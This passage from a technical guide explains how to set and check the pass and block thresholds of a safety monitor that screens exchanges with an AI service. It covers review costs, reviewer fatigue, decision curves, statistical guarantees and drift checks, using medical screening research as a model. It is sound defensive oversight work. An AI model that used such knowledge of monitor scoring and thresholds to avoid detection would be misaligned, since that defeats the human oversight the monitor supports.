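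The share of reviewed exchanges that are harmful is a misleading measure of the policy. When the service escalates its least confident decisions, 23% of reviewed exchanges are harmful, compared with 1% when reviews fill outward. But the single threshold would have automatically blocked most of the harm that reviewers find under the first policy.

The limit has the same effect as raising the weight of a review from 0.1 to 0.82 false blocks. Since the actual weight is 0.1, each additional review would yield a net gain worth as much as avoiding about 0.72 false blocks, so the operator should hire more reviewers if possible. With 10,000 reviews a day, the zone would run from 2.19 to 2.61 and net benefit would reach 718.

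### When more cases arrive than staff can read

In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) use the term "realised net benefit" for the net benefit that remains when resources are limited. Their example is a model for admitting patients to intensive care when only three beds are available. They distinguish this absolute limit from a relative one, where the hospital can convert surgical beds for very high-risk patients. Conversion recovers some of the lost benefit, but false positives then carry a higher penalty. A monitor's operator might similarly borrow specialists from another team for the most serious cases.

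Suppose the operator keeps the thresholds of 1.67 and 2.98, which assume enough reviewers, but the staff read only 2,000 of the 46,300 escalated exchanges, chosen at random. The result depends on what happens to the rest:

| Treatment of unreviewed exchanges | Realised net benefit |
|---|---|
| Pass them all | 507 |
| Block them all | 450 |
| Block those above 2.27 and pass the others | 657 |

The planned net benefit was 784. Falling back on the single threshold avoids most of the loss, and choosing the 2,000 cases nearest that threshold for review brings the net benefit to 666.

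A simulation at Stanford Hospital shows a similar loss. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) studied a model that predicts which patients will die within a year, so that staff can discuss their wishes for future care. The General Medicine service admitted about nine patients a day, and they simulated 5,000 days with different limits on how many conversations staff could hold. If staff have time for only one patient, correctly flagging a second and third brings no benefit. Limited capacity and early discharge reduced the net benefit considerably. Adding a way to hold the conversation after discharge was likely to help more than adding capacity in the hospital.

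The simulation limited only the number of correctly flagged patients that staff could help. For a monitor, false alarms also use up review capacity, and they make up about 99% of the cases in the cost-based zone. The monitor's equivalent of an outpatient appointment would be a later review of exchanges that the service has already passed. This review can't undo an answer, but it can still lead to action on an account or stop an agent's remaining steps.

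### Workload in breast screening

A Dutch study of 41,469 mammography examinations, reported in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), provides evidence from real cases on how much work a selective classifier can save. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the examinations and tested them on the other half. For each examination, the AI model produced a probability of cancer and a measure of uncertainty. The model's result was used alone when the uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the examination when it was high.

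Radiologists still had to do 61.9% of their usual reading. The programme would have recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 23.9 under standard double reading, and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6.7. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain. Cancer was about as common among the certain examinations as among the uncertain ones (9.8 and 8.6 per 1,000). The uncertainty measure therefore indicated how hard an examination was to classify, rather than how likely the woman was to have cancer.

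The measure was the entropy of the model's average score for the most suspicious region, which is highest at a score of 50%. Using it resembles escalating the least confident decisions, the policy that did worst in the running example. It can work here if scores near 50% lie close to the threshold for recall. That is possible because a model's scores don't have to match true probabilities. Sarah Verboom, the lead researcher, says in the RSNA release that neural networks tend to be overconfident. A monitor's operator should check what the score means before copying the rule.

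The study was retrospective, so the radiologists had read the images without the AI sorting them first. Verboom also told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably won't carry over directly to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each examination. The AI alone would have made 19% of the recalls, but most women in screening programmes want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

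Some prospective evidence also supports letting AI clear cases. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto describes a study in which radiologists read only about a third of examinations and the AI excluded the rest as low-risk. The cancer detection rate rose by 15% and the recall rate by nearly as much. The detection rate omits any cancers in the unread examinations, so judging whether those examinations were safe to exclude requires follow-up.

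### Learning which cases to hand over

Chow's rule treats the reviewer as fixed. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, instead jointly trained a classifier and a rule for handing cases to an expert, using examples of the expert's decisions. Such a system can learn which kinds of cases the expert handles well and which poorly. For a monitor, this would replace the single sensitivity and specificity in the formulas with estimates for each kind of exchange. The operator would have to collect reviewers' decisions on all kinds of exchanges, including those the service normally passes or blocks.

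Early work of this kind did not limit how many cases the expert could take. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), recent methods include workload limits but still mostly learn their rules in advance from stored data. That paper studies systems that learn each reviewer's strengths while in use.

Ranking cases by risk alone can also waste capacity. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can change the outcome, how much the outcome matters and the resources the review takes. On its benchmark, ranking by risk and by review value performed almost equally on one measure of exposure to wrong answers when reviewers could check 20% of cases, but ranking by review value did better on a second measure at every review budget. That advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which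 types of error a reviewer can act on, so it is stronger evidence for considering review value in general than for any particular ranking.

Language models that act as judges also need rules for handing over cases. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes three model judges in sequence. Each may query its model up to a fixed number of times. If those queries don't settle the label, the case goes to the next judge or, after the third, to a person. With the recommended minimum of 100 queries per judge, a hard case can use 300 queries and still need a person to review it. A majority vote of three queries had comparable accuracy with a fraction of the queries.

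That system doesn't distinguish cases the judge couldn't decide from cases it was confident needed a specialist. When reviewers are short of time, the cases that confidently need a specialist should keep their place in the queue, while the operator can settle some of the undecided ones with the single threshold.

### Thresholds that move with the queue

Social media companies already use two thresholds to decide which posts people review. Lykouris and Weng (2024) report in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in spring 2023, or four million posts per reviewer. They show that reviewing borderline posts is the best use of limited capacity if the AI's uncertainty is the same for every kind of post. When it isn't, reviewing a post further from the border can be more useful, because a reviewer is more likely to overturn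 the automatic decision.

Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to changes in traffic and staffing. They create a long queue on busy days and leave reviewers idle on quiet ones, while the system makes mistakes those idle reviewers could have prevented. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review only if the expected harm from deciding it automatically exceeds the harm from the delay that reviewing it would cause. They estimate the harm from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this did substantially better than rules that didn't account for the queue.

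Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a similar rule for a language model that can pass questions to experts. If h is the probability that the model's answer is correct and c_e the cost of a wrong answer, the system should hand the question over when

(1 − h)c_e > M

Here M is the cost of one more review, including the expected increase in future costs from a longer queue. If experts finish at most one case per period, the expected waiting cost of clearing b cases is proportional to b(b + 1), so doubling a long queue almost quadruples this cost.

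For a monitor, M takes the place of c in the threshold formulas. As the queue grows, both thresholds move towards 2.27:

| Cost of one more review, including delay | Thresholds | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.67 and 2.98 | 46,300 |
| 0.5 | 2.10 and 2.75 | 14,900 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 and 2.38 | 3,500 |

An operator could calculate such a table in advance and switch to a different row each time the queue reaches a set length. This is cruder than the optimal rule but much easier to explain and check.

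Learning from reviews is also difficult because only the cases the system escalates are checked. If the first few reviews make the system look too reliable, it stops escalating cases and the mistake is never found. The algorithm of Saketos and colleagues therefore uses a lower estimate of the model's accuracy than the data indicate until enough reviews have come in. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions with Qwen language models. On the medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts cleared every case before the next question, but it was necessary for good results when they worked more slowly.

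The method assumes that experts are always right, and it covers only whether to accept the model's answer. A monitor also needs labels from exchanges it blocks. The random audits used to estimate prevalence can supply labels for both blocked and passed exchanges, and they reduce net benefit only slightly even when reviewers are scarce. Setting aside 200 of the 2,000 daily reviews for audits would lower it by about 1.5.

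### Reviewers who miss things

Psychologists have found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Harmful cases are rare for monitor reviewers, making up only about one in 90 cases in the band around the single threshold. Repeated false alarms can also lead people to dismiss alerts without reading them properly, and attention declines during long, monotonous work.

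*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the typical 50. The paper's system, FALCON, accounts for how many cases a reviewer has already handled. In the paper's simulations, reviewers improve briefly as they warm up and then decline. For one set of images, accuracy peaked between 80% and 100% and fell towards 40% to 50% in a session of 200 images. At every level of coverage, FALCON was more accurate than methods that ignored fatigue.

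However, the reviewers were all simulated, and they were as likely to misjudge an easy image as a hard one. The experiments show how to use a known fatigue curve, but an operator would still have to measure that curve for real reviewers of AI exchanges.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how reviewer fatigue affects an escalation policy for AI coding agents. The reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of cases exceeds a set capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 cases, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the monitor escalated everything, and 42% got through when it escalated the riskiest 64% of actions. With a capacity of 50, 39% got through when it escalated everything, and 22% got through at the best escalation rate, which was 72%.

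As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The best rates are also specific to the test set, because 83 of its 125 actions were dangerous. In ordinary traffic, where almost all actions are safe, the best escalation rate would be far lower. The general point still holds for the running example. Near the single threshold, the net value of a review, in false blocks, is

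0.99 × (Se + Sp − 1) − 0.1

This is 0.74 for the usual reviewer. Doubling each reviewer's workload would therefore increase the total benefit unless the sum of sensitivity and specificity fell from 1.85 to below about 1.5.

A fall in sensitivity moves both thresholds. With enough reviewers and the specificity unchanged, the example gives:

| Reviewer sensitivity | Best thresholds | Reviews a day | Net benefit with thresholds left at 1.67 and 2.98 | Net benefit with the best thresholds |
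|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.67 and 2.98 | 46,300 | 784 | 784 |
| 0.70 | 1.75 and 2.61 | 35,400 | 705 | 723 |
| 0.50 | 1.87 and 2.44 | 23,800 | 625 | 683 |

The block threshold moves more than the pass threshold. If sensitivity falls to 0.50 and the operator doesn't notice, the whole review process does worse than the single threshold without reviewers, which has a net benefit of 651.

Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in *Clinician in the loop* that doctors working at the limits of their time and attention can't be relied on to catch AI errors. The article describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To overrule the tool, the doctor must write a justification and risk liability if the tool turns out to be right. Reviewers of flagged exchanges have much the same incentives to defer to the monitor, though the article doesn't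 measure how often doctors defer.

If deference lowered the reviewer's specificity from 0.95 to 0.80 in the example, the pass threshold would rise from 1.67 to 1.90 and the block threshold would fall slightly, from 2.98 to 2.91. Hiding the monitor score until the reviewer has reached a verdict could reduce deference. Requiring a written reason for confirming a block as well as for releasing an exchange could also help, because agreeing with the monitor would no longer be the easier choice.

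An operator can detect such changes by mixing cases with known answers into the queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this for people who approve the actions of AI agents. It also recommends setting a maximum workload per reviewer and recording how long cases have been waiting, how long each review takes and how often reviewers overrule the system. If the workload exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

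By adding 100 known harmful cases to the review queue, an operator could measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points. The added cases would also make harm more common in the queue, which might reduce the low-prevalence effect. But they have to be as hard to judge as real escalated exchanges, and reviewers mustn't be able to recognise them as tests.

### How the two approaches differ

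| | Diagnostic thresholds | Selective classification |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Known prevalence and costs, and a reviewer with known accuracy | A confidence score that ranks cases correctly by expected loss |
| Optimises | The expected value of each decision | The error among decided cases at a given coverage |
| Usually omits | Limits on reviews, queues and tired reviewers | The reviewer's mistakes and the different costs of misses and false blocks |

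Work on selective classification often leaves out costs on purpose. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), El-Yaniv and Wiener considered cost models unsuitable because the cost of declining to decide is often hard to quantify. That is a reasonable objection to choosing c, and an operator who fixes the number of reviews doesn't have to choose it. The operator still needs the ratio between H and B to know where to centre the escalation zone.

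Selective risk, the usual measure of success, also ignores what happens after escalation. It counts only the predictions that the system accepts, as *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) notes. A monitor can therefore improve its selective risk by escalating more of the harmful exchanges, even if the reviewers release all of them. Net benefit counts the final outcome, so it is the better measure when the people or models that review escalated exchanges make mistakes.

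Selective classification has the better tools for improving the score itself. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) attributes the gap between a real selective classifier and an ideal one to five sources, including noise in the cases, errors in ranking them and changes after deployment. A developer can use this breakdown to decide whether to collect more data, improve the confidence score or retrain for new traffic, whereas a threshold calculation treats the score as fixed.

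It also warns that selective classifiers may defer far more often on some groups, and that institutions could use uncertainty as an excuse not to serve people they would rather avoid. In the Dutch mammography study, younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, but they still received the standard double reading. On an AI service with too few reviewers, people whose exchanges are harder to judge would wait longest.

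## Testing the thresholds before and after deployment

Net benefit depends on H, B and c, and an operator is rarely sure of any of them. Before launch, the operator should check whether the chosen thresholds still do better than simpler policies if those values are different. Medical researchers use decision curves for this.

### Decision curves

Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It starts from the threshold probability, the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. This number determines which patients count as positive, and its odds determine how much a false positive counts against a true positive. With N patients and a threshold probability t,

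net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t)

For a monitor with one threshold, t/(1 − t) is H/B.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives an example with 100 men who might need a prostate biopsy, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. A new marker would select 72 of the men, including 22 with cancer. At a threshold of 10%, an unnecessary biopsy counts 1/9 as much as a cancer found. Biopsying everyone then has a net benefit of 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 per 100 men, compared with 22 − 50/9 = 16.4 for using the marker. At a threshold of 20%, the marker is better, with a net benefit of 9.5 compared with 6.3 for biopsying everyone.

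A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, alongside a line for treating everyone and a line at zero for treating no one. A test is worth using only at thresholds where its curve is above both lines, which for this marker means above about 11%. The researcher should choose a plausible range of thresholds beforehand. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* counts recommending a threshold based on the results as a mistake.

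### Extending net benefit to three actions

The formula covers only two actions, treating and not treating. The version for three actions below is worked out here, but it has a precedent in the "test harm" that Vickers and colleagues subtract from net benefit. If doctors would do at most 30 scans to find one cancer with a perfect scan, each scan costs 1/30 of a cancer found. Reviews have the same kind of cost, but only escalated exchanges incur it:

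net benefit = harmful exchanges blocked automatically + harmful exchanges caught in review − (H/B) × benign exchanges blocked − (c/B) × reviews

The count of blocked benign exchanges includes those that reviewers block by mistake. For the cost-based thresholds in the running example, the result is 868 − 37.5 − 46.3 = 784 harmful exchanges a day. The next table applies the formula to several policies, with H = 1 throughout. Only the thresholds in the last row change with the costs. Passing everything scores zero in every column.

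| Policy | B = 10, c = 0.1 | B = 100, c = 0.1 | B = 1,000, c = 0.1 | B = 100, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based zone, 1.67 to 2.98 | 30 | 784 | 860 | 599 |
| Grey zone, 1.69 to 4.22 | 135 | 756 | 819 | 571 |
| Single threshold, 2.27 | −400 | 651 | 756 | 651 |
| Two-graph ROC zone, 1.36 to 1.65 | −4,614 | 390 | 891 | 239 |
| Review everything | −14,095 | −600 | 750 | −4,600 |
| Block everything | −98,900 | −8,990 | 1 | −8,990 |
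| Cost-based zone, recalculated for each column | 541 | 784 | 923 | 682 |

The cost-based zone is the best fixed-threshold policy when B is between about 34 and 600. The grey zone is better below that range because it automatically blocks few benign exchanges, and the two-graph ROC zone is better above it because it lets few harmful exchanges through. When B is 100, the cost-based zone does worse than the single threshold if a review is weighted at more than about 0.39 false blocks.

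Reviewing every exchange is a poor policy even if reviews are free, because the reviewer would wrongly block about 50,000 benign exchanges a day and net benefit would be only about 400.

An operator shouldn't choose a policy by averaging net benefit across the columns. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) explains that researchers should compare decision curves at each threshold, and that combining net benefit over a range causes problems. In the first three columns, the grey zone has a higher average than the cost-based zone, 570 to 558, when net benefit is measured in harmful exchanges. Converting each column to false blocks before averaging reverses the order, because a harmful exchange is worth 10 false blocks in the first column and 1,000 in the third. It is better to decide which values of B are plausible and look for a policy that does well for all of them.

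### Whether the difference has to be statistically significant

Statisticians disagree about whether net benefit needs confidence intervals. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) provides a way to calculate them. It also addresses overfitting, which makes a model look too good when researchers build and test it on the same data. In the paper's simulations, repeated tenfold cross-validation corrected for overfitting best.

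But *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, which Vickers also co-wrote, argues that statistical significance shouldn't determine the choice. For example, someone choosing between two buses home should take the one that has been faster on average, even if the difference isn't significant. On this view, a confidence interval is mainly useful for deciding whether to collect more data. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) gives uncertainty more weight, suggesting that if the benefit is too uncertain, more data may be desirable before changing an established practice.

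Suppose an operator compares the cost-based zone with the grey zone on the same 100 harmful and 10,000 benign exchanges, weighted to match live prevalence. The cost-based zone would be ahead by 28 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −12 to 68. An operator who required statistical significance would treat the two as equal, even though this result would mean the cost-based zone had about a 91% chance of being better.

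If neither policy is in use yet, the operator should choose the one with the higher estimate. Requiring a statistically significant difference makes more sense when switching is expensive, for example because reviewers need retraining. The operator can also include that cost in the comparison, which is more precise than a significance test.

### A regulator's version of the same test

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have used a closely related measure for AI that removes low-risk mammograms from radiologists' queues. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, point out that studies often apply such a device retrospectively to mammograms that radiologists have already read. Removing mammograms can then only lower sensitivity and raise specificity, so these two measures can't show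 whether the device helps. They combine the two into one score:

score = sensitivity − (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)/(π × U)

Here π is the prevalence of cancer, and U is the benefit of recalling a woman with cancer divided by the harm of recalling a healthy one. The score is net benefit divided by prevalence, with U in place of B/H. The value of U used for the United States is 162, an earlier estimate that assumes experienced radiologists already use the best possible threshold.

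In one US dataset, removing 19% of mammograms lowered sensitivity from 90.6% to 90.1% and raised specificity from 93.5% to 94.2%. The score rose from 0.850 to 0.851, with a 72% probability that the true change was an improvement. Removing 30% lowered the score to 0.835, and removing half lowered it to 0.793. With U estimated at 111 for Norwegian data, removing 70% of mammograms reduced the equivalent score by about 10%.

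These scores don't include the reading time saved, which is the main reason for using such a device. Subtracting a penalty for each reading, as in the three-action formula, changes the assessment. For every 10,000 women, removing 30% of the US mammograms saves 3,000 readings and loses the equivalent of about one detected cancer. With U at 162, the removal is worthwhile if the penalty for a reading is more than about 6% of the penalty for a false recall.

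The weakest part of the method is the estimate of U, which is wrong if radiologists recall too many or too few women. An operator who inferred B from a monitor's current threshold in the same way would tend to conclude that that threshold was right.

A fair test of a pass threshold should also separate the misses it causes from those that would have happened anyway. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, did this for 114,229 mammograms:

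| Mammograms removed by AI | Cancers among them | Cancers that radiologists had caught |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 49 | 30 |
| 75% | 223 | 141 |

Only the cases in the last column count as losses from using the AI. In the running example, the cost-based policy passes 92 harmful exchanges a day, and the reviewer would have caught 83 of them.

Bernstein and colleagues also consider that radiologists might find more cancers when they have fewer mammograms to read. If radiologists found 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in the remaining mammograms, the lower threshold would not increase the total number of missed cancers. But the 30% is hypothetical, and an operator shouldn't assume a similar gain for reviewers without measuring it.

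### How many labelled cases a threshold needs

Suppose a pass threshold lets through none of the harmful exchanges in a test set. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of this happening with n random harmful exchanges is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below r, the operator needs this chance to be at most 5%, which means

n ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − r), or about 3/r

Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 harmful exchanges if the test allows no misses, or 473 if it allows one. Supporting a claim that the false-block rate is below 0.05% takes 5,990 benign exchanges with no false blocks.

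In the running example, a false-block rate of 0.05% means 500 false blocks a day. The grey zone's block threshold of 4.22 should cause only 12. A test with 5,990 benign exchanges would probably contain no false blocks at that threshold, but it could plausibly also contain none if the true number were close to 500 a day. With 500 a day, only 18% of automatic blocks would be justified, instead of the intended 90%. Showing that there are no more than 12 false blocks a day would take about 240,000 labelled benign exchanges.

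It takes much less work to run the monitor on live traffic without enforcing its decisions, as Anthropic did in its shadow deployment, and label the exchanges it would have blocked. At this threshold, it would block 123 exchanges a day, so after two or three days the operator could label 300 of them and estimate the harmful share to within about three percentage points.

All these figures assume that the test exchanges are a random sample of the exchanges the monitor will see. Twenty rewordings of the same request provide little more evidence than one. The operator must also fix the threshold before looking at the test results, or use a method that accounts for choosing it from the same data.

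### Thresholds with a guarantee

Schirmer and colleagues describe two such methods. Their monitors have one threshold, but an operator can apply the same methods to a pass threshold. Suppose k of n labelled harmful exchanges score below it, and the operator wants a miss rate of at most ε. The first method, conformal risk control, chooses the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next harmful exchange as a miss, which allows for the limited number of labels. The method guarantees a miss rate of at most ε on average over all the labelled sets the operator might have drawn, but the rate can be higher with an unlucky set.

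The second method calculates an upper confidence bound on the miss rate and chooses the highest threshold for which that bound is at most ε. The true miss rate then exceeds ε for at most a chosen share of possible labelled sets, such as 5%.

The stronger guarantee requires a lower pass threshold. With 299 harmful exchanges and a limit of 5%, conformal risk control allows 14 misses in the labelled set, while the bound that Schirmer and colleagues use allows 7. In the running example, the pass threshold would typically be 1.36 with conformal risk control and 1.07 with the bound. If the block threshold stays at 2.98, the lower pass threshold would increase reviews from about 87,000 a day to about 142,000. Ten times as many labels would reduce the 142,000 to about 101,000.

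Schirmer and colleagues measured false alarms from both methods on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, and both methods stayed within the chosen limits. They also tested two more complex monitors that use the whole sequence of scores, and one of these exceeded its false alarm limit in some tests. On mathematics, the simple thresholds raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution, earlier than the complex monitors did, but the complex monitors caught more wrong solutions overall.

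The guarantee doesn't make a weak monitor useful. A checker trained on similar data caught nearly all the harmful exchanges in one collection, while the general-purpose guard model Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% in another. When Schirmer and colleagues limited misses instead of false alarms, misses stayed within the limit, but strict limits led to high false alarm rates.

A monitor with two thresholds needs one guarantee on misses at the pass threshold and another on false blocks at the block threshold. If each holds with 97.5% confidence, both hold with at least 95% confidence.

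### Guarantees when prevalence changes

The miss rate depends only on the scores of harmful exchanges, and the false-block rate only on the scores of benign ones. If harmful exchanges become ten times rarer but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, neither rate changes and the guarantees still hold.

A guarantee about predictive value would fail in the same situation, because the positive predictive value compares the numbers of harmful and benign exchanges blocked:

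positive predictive value = π × Se/[π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)]

Here Se and Sp describe the block threshold. This is why the grey zone missed its target of 90% justified blocks when prevalence fell.

An operator can calculate a minimum predictive value to commit to from the guarantees for the two classes and the lowest plausible prevalence of harmful exchanges. Suppose the monitor automatically blocks at least 10% of harmful exchanges and at most 0.001% of benign ones. If at least 0.05% of exchanges are harmful, at least 83% of automatic blocks are justified.

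Guarantees within a class can still fail if the cases in that class change, for example if users start asking for a kind of harmful help that the labelled set doesn't contain.

### Reporting the undecided cases

Leaving out inconclusive results makes a test look better than it is. Shinkins and colleagues describe an alternative to accuracy called "effectiveness", which divides correct results by all valid results, including the inconclusive ones. For the bladder cancer scan, accuracy was 99% without the inconclusive results, while effectiveness was 84%. But they warn that readers may overlook an unfamiliar measure and rely on sensitivity and specificity.

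A monitor's reported sensitivity should include the harmful exchanges that reviewers catch as well as those blocked automatically, so that it measures the share the service stops. With the cost-based thresholds, this sensitivity is 87%, compared with 51% for automatic blocks alone.

A report on a monitor with two thresholds should contain:

- the numbers of harmful and benign exchanges passed, escalated and blocked, and what reviewers decided about the escalated ones
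- the distribution of scores in each class, with both thresholds marked
- how and when the operator chose the thresholds, and which data the operator used
- the values of H, B and c, and the net benefit of simpler policies over a plausible range of costs
- the estimated prevalence, with its date and margin of error
- coverage for harmful exchanges as well as for all exchanges, and for each product and large user group
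- the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity on escalated exchanges
- the number of exchanges the monitor couldn't score, and the number left out because their correct label was unclear

Shinkins and colleagues recommend much of this for medical tests, including reporting the distribution of raw results and fully explaining how researchers chose the thresholds. An operator may not want to publish exact thresholds, because they could help people avoid detection, but can still give them to an outside auditor.

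### Checks after launch

Some failures show up in the daily counts, but finding others requires people to label a sample. The next table shows how four changes would affect the running example if the operator kept the cost-based thresholds.

| Change | Exchanges escalated | Harmful exchanges among them | Automatic blocks | Harmful share of automatic blocks | Harmful exchanges passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
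| None | 46,300 | 399 | 1,960 | 26% | 92 |
| Benign scores rise by 0.1 | 56,500 | 399 | 2,510 | 20% | 92 |
| Harmful exchanges double | 46,700 | 798 | 2,470 | 41% | 184 |
| Harmful scores fall by 1 | 46,400 | 465 | 1,620 | 10% | 371 |
| Two thirds of harmful exchanges disappear | 46,100 | 133 | 1,620 | 10% | 31 |

The size of the indeterminate zone takes no extra work to measure and is very sensitive to changes in benign traffic. It varies by about 0.5% from day to day by chance, so a 22% rise after a small shift in benign scores would be obvious at once. However, it hardly responds to changes in harmful traffic, because nearly all escalated exchanges are benign.

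Auditing automatic blocks helps explain why their number has changed. A rise could come from more harmful exchanges or from the monitor scoring benign exchanges higher, and reviewers can distinguish the two by checking what share of the blocked exchanges were harmful. Labelling 300 blocked exchanges is enough to estimate that share to within about five percentage points.

The last two rows look the same in the block counts, but one is good news and the other means four times as many harmful exchanges are getting through. The operator can tell them apart by counting the harmful exchanges among those escalated and passed. Reviewers block many benign exchanges by mistake, so an expert has to check their "harmful" verdicts before the operator counts them.

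When auditing passed exchanges, the operator should concentrate on those scoring just below the pass threshold. In the example, exchanges scoring from 1 to 1.67 account for 75% of the missed harm but 12% of passed traffic. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges from this range would normally contain about 6 harmful ones, or about 19 if the scores of harmful exchanges fell by 1. The operator should still sample some exchanges with lower scores, since a new kind of harm might score near 0.

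Agreement between reviewers reveals a drop in specificity much more clearly than a drop in sensitivity. Two reviewers with the usual 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, judging the same escalated exchanges independently, agree about 90% of the time. If both reviewers' specificity drops to 90%, agreement falls to 82%. But if their sensitivity drops to 70% instead, agreement changes by only about 0.2 percentage points, because so few escalated exchanges are harmful. To detect a drop in sensitivity, the operator has to mix known harmful cases into the queue.

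Calibration is easier to check at the block threshold than at the pass threshold. About 7.8% of exchanges that score near the block threshold of 2.98 should be harmful, so a sample of 500 labeled exchanges there would include about 39 harmful ones. Near the pass threshold of 1.67, the expected share is 0.17%, and a sample of 500 would probably include one harmful exchange or none. The operator needs about 10,000 labels there to estimate the share to within half its value.

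Checking often also causes false alarms. Even if nothing changed, a weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would raise at least one false alarm in 93% of years. Schirmer and colleagues cite research on confidence sequences, which test whether a model's error risk remains acceptable at every point after deployment. A simpler option is to investigate only large changes or those that persist for several weeks.

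The operator should recalculate the thresholds when:

- the monitor, the model it watches, the policy or a product changes, ideally before the new version starts blocking anything
- the number of escalated exchanges moves more than 10% from its usual level for that day of the week
- the harmful share of automatic blocks leaves the range from 21% to 31%
- the prevalence estimate changes by more than a factor of two
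- the reviewer's sensitivity or specificity changes enough that new thresholds would noticeably raise net benefit

These limits suit the running example, and a smaller service would need wider ones because its counts vary more by chance.

New thresholds aren't always the right response. If scores for harmful cases have fallen because of a new kind of misuse, lowering the pass threshold will catch some of it but require many more reviews, while retraining the monitor on the new cases may restore the gap between harmful and harmless scores. If reviewers have become less accurate because they are overworked, the operator should reduce their workload before changing the thresholds to fit their mistakes.
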